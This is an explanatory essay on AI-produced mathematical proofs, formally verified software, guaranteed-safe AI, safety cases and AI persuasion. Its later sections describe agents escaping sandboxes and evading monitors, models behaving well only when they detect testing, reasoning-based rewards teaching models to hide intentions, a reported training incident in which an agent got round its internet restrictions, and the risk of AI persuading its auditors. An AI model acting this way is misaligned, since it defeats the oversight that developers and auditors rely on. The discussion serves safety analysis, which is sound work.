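Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This overlooks the possibility of a mistake in the theorem's statement, which the kernels could not detect, but the comparison with Mathlib makes such a mistake very unlikely. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at approximately zero. This is a personal judgement, but it is hard to name a specific error that could have survived all the checks.

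### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. They are the subject of another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The problem is, roughly, whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that such a flow can stop being smooth. According to TASR's summary, the speed of the flow can grow without limit in a finite time under certain conditions.

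The conditions matter because the Clay Institute's official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Two say that a smooth flow stays smooth when no outside force acts on it, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats in every direction. The other two say that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, the smoothness breaks down. Someone could therefore solve the problem by finding a force that makes a smooth flow break down, without settling whether flows stay smooth when no force acts on them.

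OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean, as Computational Complexity reported the next day. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line using Mathlib's zeta function, but a statement about blow-up needs definitions of a smooth solution, its pressure, its energy and the force. A reader has to check each definition against the official description. For instance, if the formal definition of a solution were too narrow, there might be no solution for reasons unrelated to fluids.

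Unlike Alpöge, OpenAI also published a paper, so mathematicians could see where the ideas came from. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the announcement a milestone but stressed that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. In a dispute over credit, critics accused OpenAI of bullying Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a rival proof. On 20 November, the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

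### Understanding, the prize and a rival draft

Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

Anthropic had handled a smaller result differently in August. Claude had found a new partial result about the zeros of the zeta function, and Anthropic reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the argument to see how it related to earlier work. Another colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version, which passed Comparator. A result can have both a formal proof and a human explanation, but the explanation can take much longer to produce.

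Some work on explaining the proof began almost immediately. Rubinstein had released a draft explaining the mathematical methods by 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues released much shorter Lean versions, including one meant for people to read. Even that version is about five times as long as Hales's formal proof of the Jordan curve theorem. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had yet published a complete account for human readers.

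The Clay Institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. They do not cover proofs that consist of code or depend so heavily on an AI system. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". As of early December, the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the money.

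Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public a separate draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI, partly because he worried that a model might reproduce his ideas without crediting him. His approach is completely different from Alpöge's. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctoral thesis, considered the argument credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said the draft was not ready to be submitted or circulated.

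The formal proof shows that Masullo's conclusion is true but leaves his argument as uncertain as before. If his argument works, mathematicians would have two unrelated proofs, and his may explain the theorem better than 17 million lines of Lean. Referees will have to judge his argument in the ordinary way, unless someone formalises it.

### Whether an unread proof gives knowledge

Daniel Litt described the proof as "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. Mathematicians generally accept both points but disagree about whether such a proof gives them mathematical knowledge or only very good evidence.

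One argument that a computer check gives knowledge is that mathematicians know most theorems by relying on other people's checks. A number theorist can know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without having checked Wiles's proof, because a few trustworthy experts have. The evidence for Alpöge's theorem is better in one way, because a doubter with a powerful enough computer can repeat every check on the Lean proof. Nobody can exactly repeat a referee's check, which depends on one person's attention on particular days. Someone who denies that the Lean check gives knowledge would apparently have to deny that mathematicians know most of the theorems they cite.

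An opponent can reply that trust in experts has always depended on somebody having followed the argument. No single person has read all the thousands of pages behind the classification of finite simple groups, but each part had authors who understood why it was true. With Alpöge's proof, trust depends instead on a message printed by a computer. Anyone who relies on that message is relying on processors, compilers and the honesty of whoever ran the program, much as a chemist relies on an instrument. On this view, the proof also lacks what Easwaran calls transferability, because no expert can become convinced just by considering each of its 17 million lines.

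The reply identifies a real difference but doesn't show that there is no knowledge. People know many things through instruments, and several independent kernels are more reliable than a tired reader with a long proof. Transferability seems more like something mathematicians want from a proof than a condition for knowing that its conclusion is true. The same issue arose over the four colour theorem. Appel and Haken, however, understood their own method and left only the cases to the computer, while in 2026 the author of the proof did not fully understand the method either.

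For many purposes, it is enough to know that the hypothesis is true, without understanding why. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if it is. For example, the primality test described earlier has a computer try smaller numbers picked at random. Gary Miller and Eric Bach showed that if the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, the computer doesn't need to pick at random. If a large odd number n is not prime, at least one number up to 2(ln n)² will reveal this. For a number with 100 digits, the computer has to try at most about 106,000 numbers. If the generalised hypothesis is true, passing all of these tests proves that the number is prime.

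Extending the result does require understanding it. Alpöge expects the method to reach a wider class of functions, but anyone trying this has to know which steps use special properties of Dirichlet's functions. That is hard to learn from code that its own author calls garbage. According to IBTimes Australia, Maynard was thrilled by the news, although he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI system had produced the proof. He said that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true, and that someone now has to find the essential ideas in an enormous formalisation. Terence Tao expected the result to take time to absorb, while Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, was confident that an explanation mathematicians could follow would emerge.

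The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs because they give understanding as well as the highest degree of certainty. It asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving values like these may be worth a delay in results. For the Riemann hypothesis, such a delay would have meant withholding a correct proof until somebody could explain it. Alpöge could then have given a better account of the argument, but other mathematicians would have had to wait to use the theorem or help simplify the proof.

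Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, asks what mathematicians should do if a central conjecture is true but its shortest proof has 10 billion lines. Waiting for a shorter proof would not help, because none would exist. As described earlier, some provable statements are like this, although nobody has shown that a famous conjecture is one of them. The Riemann hypothesis evidently does not need 10 billion lines, since 17 million were enough. For a statement that did, mathematicians would have to accept a proof that only machines could check or go without one.

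## Machine arguments about the world

A kernel could settle whether Alpöge's proof was correct because the Riemann hypothesis follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. Most arguments people get from machines are about medicine, policy, software or the safety of the machines. These arguments rely on facts about the world, which no kernel can check.

### Valid and sound arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A kernel can check validity, but establishing soundness usually requires evidence as well.

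Suppose a model tells a nurse that a child can safely take four 250 mg doses a day of some invented medicine. It gives the following argument:

| Step | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The child weighs 20 kg. | Weigh the child |
| This child can safely take up to 60 mg a day for each kilogram of body weight. | Clinical trials, and the child's medical history |
| The daily limit is therefore 20 × 60 = 1,200 mg. | A kernel |
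| Four doses contain 4 × 250 = 1,000 mg, which is below the limit. | A kernel |
| The child can therefore safely take four doses a day. | A kernel, given the steps above |

If the scales measured pounds and someone wrote the number down as kilograms, the child weighs about 9 kg and the limit is about 540 mg. The recommended doses come to nearly twice that. The argument is still valid, so a kernel would accept it.

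The second premise is harder to check than the first, because it comes from trials on other children. "The children in the trial took this much without harm, so this child can too" is not a valid argument, since this child may have a kidney disease that none of the others had. It becomes valid if we add the premise that this child will react as the others did. We can make any argument valid by adding whatever premise it lacks. Doing so shows what the argument assumes but provides no evidence that the assumption is true.

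Someone also has to check statement fidelity. If the trial counted only harm that appeared within a week, the second premise uses "safe" in a weaker sense than the nurse would expect in the conclusion.

### Bugs in verified software

A program is a precise text, so people can prove theorems about it, but it runs on real computers and networks. Verified programs therefore show how reliable formal arguments are when some of their premises are about the world.

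Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data in case one of them breaks down. Such systems are hard to program because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and tested it under simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs:

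| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | The server erased its old backup before safely writing a new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check that a photo had arrived looked at the accompanying post instead |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
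| Protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate | 0 | |

The protocols are the most intricate part of these systems, and the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in them. They also reviewed known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found that many were in the protocols, even in mature systems. The proofs therefore seem to have worked well for what they covered. Random testing of compilers, which translate code for a computer to run, also supports this conclusion. By the mid-2010s it had exposed thousands of bugs in ordinary C compilers but none in the verified parts of the CompCert compiler.

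Most of the 16 bugs came from false premises. The algorithm in Chapar, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but the servers sent their updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. One bug made verified code crash because the proof did not cover memory use. A function in Verdi called itself once for each request that another server had missed, and it ran out of memory after more than 500,000 missed requests.

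One of the specification bugs shows how a proof can guarantee less than its users think. Suppose a customer's computer asks a bank to transfer £10, receives no reply and sends the request again. The bank should make only one transfer. IronFleet recognised repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this property. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

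Changes like the seven-line one are also useful for testing a specification. If someone deliberately breaks a program and the verifier still accepts it, the specification is missing something. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes automatically.

The study covers only three research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs it missed. In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected to comparing verified systems with ordinary ones. He thought verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods, to see which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is reasonable, since a team that writes a formal proof could have spent the same time on testing.

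### AI systems with proved safety guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems guarantees of this kind by combining three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system will meet the specification, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

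Suppose a factory manager wants a guarantee that a robot arm will never hit anyone. The specification is that the arm must not be moving when a person is within its reach. The assumptions in the world model are that people move at no more than 2 metres per second and that the arm stops within half a second of detecting someone. A person can cover at most 1 metre in that time, so the arm meets the specification if it starts to brake whenever anyone comes within 1 metre of its reach.

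The proof covers every path a person could take at or below that speed, so it does not need to predict where anyone will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would be a very advanced AI. But someone running at 4 metres per second will reach the arm in a quarter of a second, before it has stopped. A larger margin would protect runners too, but the robot would stop more often.

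It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but someone would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A narrower specification is sometimes enough, such as a limit on how dangerous the molecules that a medical research system proposes can be. It is easier to prove that a system meets a narrow specification, but the proof rules out fewer kinds of harm.

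Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee can allow for errors in the model, in response to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As in Hume's worry about long proofs, this bound falls as the number of steps grows, even if ε is small. Researchers also have to estimate ε from how well the model has predicted the world so far, and the world may change once people start using the system.

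They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI could choose a plan whose effects it can predict, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can test an assumption more easily once it is written down. But they can still overlook an assumption, as Verdi's developers did with memory.

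Dalrymple and colleagues expected progress in automated theorem proving to make verification much easier, and the machine proofs of 2026 support this. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis used a definition of the zeta function that people had already written and checked. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm, and faster theorem proving does little to help with writing one, which is the hardest part of the problem.

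### Safety cases

Developers can also argue that a system is safe with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case can rely on test results, incident records and expert judgement, so it does not need a complete mathematical model of the world.

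Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent will not attack outside computers during training. It argues that the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment, and that a monitor will stop it if it escapes. If each safeguard fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. But an agent that can escape the sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of all escapes, both safeguards will fail one time in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. The multiplication is easy to check, but only evidence can show whether the failures are independent.

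Test results can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, we can conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once in a million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of passing that test. To reduce that chance to 5%, the test would have to cover three million miles. Even then, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, the result may stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

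OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for safety cases for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation, because unexpected behaviour can emerge at each new level of capability.

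The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. They cover how to train a model to behave as intended, how to contain it and how to monitor it, but they do not apply to models already in use. Several would also make the evidence in a safety case more trustworthy. Under these, developers should track whether a model detects that it is being tested, because it may then behave well only during the test. They should keep records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They should also stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, since rewards based on that reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.

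The guidelines followed an incident that month in which one of OpenAI's agents got round its internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that following them fully would greatly improve on current practice. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and restructured its systems to train frontier models without live internet access. It was also using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

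Outsiders still have to take much of the evidence on trust. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The company suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and it published its own models' results. But InfoCom cites TechCrunch as saying that those figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that nobody outside the company can verify them. Anyone with a powerful enough computer, by contrast, can repeat the checks for Alpöge's proof.

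### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety argument may conclude that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure is only the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then the actual probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

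Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

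Even if the report had put the risk at one in a trillion, or at zero, the total would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to physics experiments, for which one speaker had mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the argument.

A second argument can greatly reduce the risk. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of the first argument's, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But arguments for the same conclusion often share assumptions, so their flaws may not be independent. Grunwald's theorem was false despite having two published proofs.

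Ord and colleagues think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, but they still get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

It is harder to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed, because we then have to rely on whatever other evidence we have. For a disaster that nobody had any reason to expect, the risk might still be one in a billion, and the possible flaw would hardly matter. The rule therefore matters most for dangers that would seem fairly likely without the argument for safety.

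Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be flawed by considering its theory, model and calculations separately. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the earth, for example, astronomers use a theory of gravity, a model of where the asteroid and planets are and how they are moving, and a calculation of their paths. Suppose the theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one fault is about 2.1%. A formal proof that the calculation is correct would reduce this only to about 1.1%.

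### Persuasive arguments

People who cannot check a machine's premises may judge its argument by how convincing they find it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this is a poor test. In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated how far they agreed with a policy before and after discussing it by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which.

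On a 100-point scale, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and they could win up to £1,000. They did not improve significantly after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

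In another experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. An AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

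People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were linked to changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones, and they were also linked to the feeling of having learned a lot.

This evidence has limits. The link between persuasion and the number of claims comes from comparing 13 groups, and limiting the AI changed the speed and length of its responses as well as its claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether each extra claim persuades people a little or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

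The participants were members of the public who talked for about 14 minutes, so a specialist with time to check sources would probably do better. But specialists are short of time too, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with harmful aims could use persuasion to influence its auditors. If a machine gives an auditor 37 reasons to believe that it is safe, the auditor should check them and not feel more confident until some have held up.
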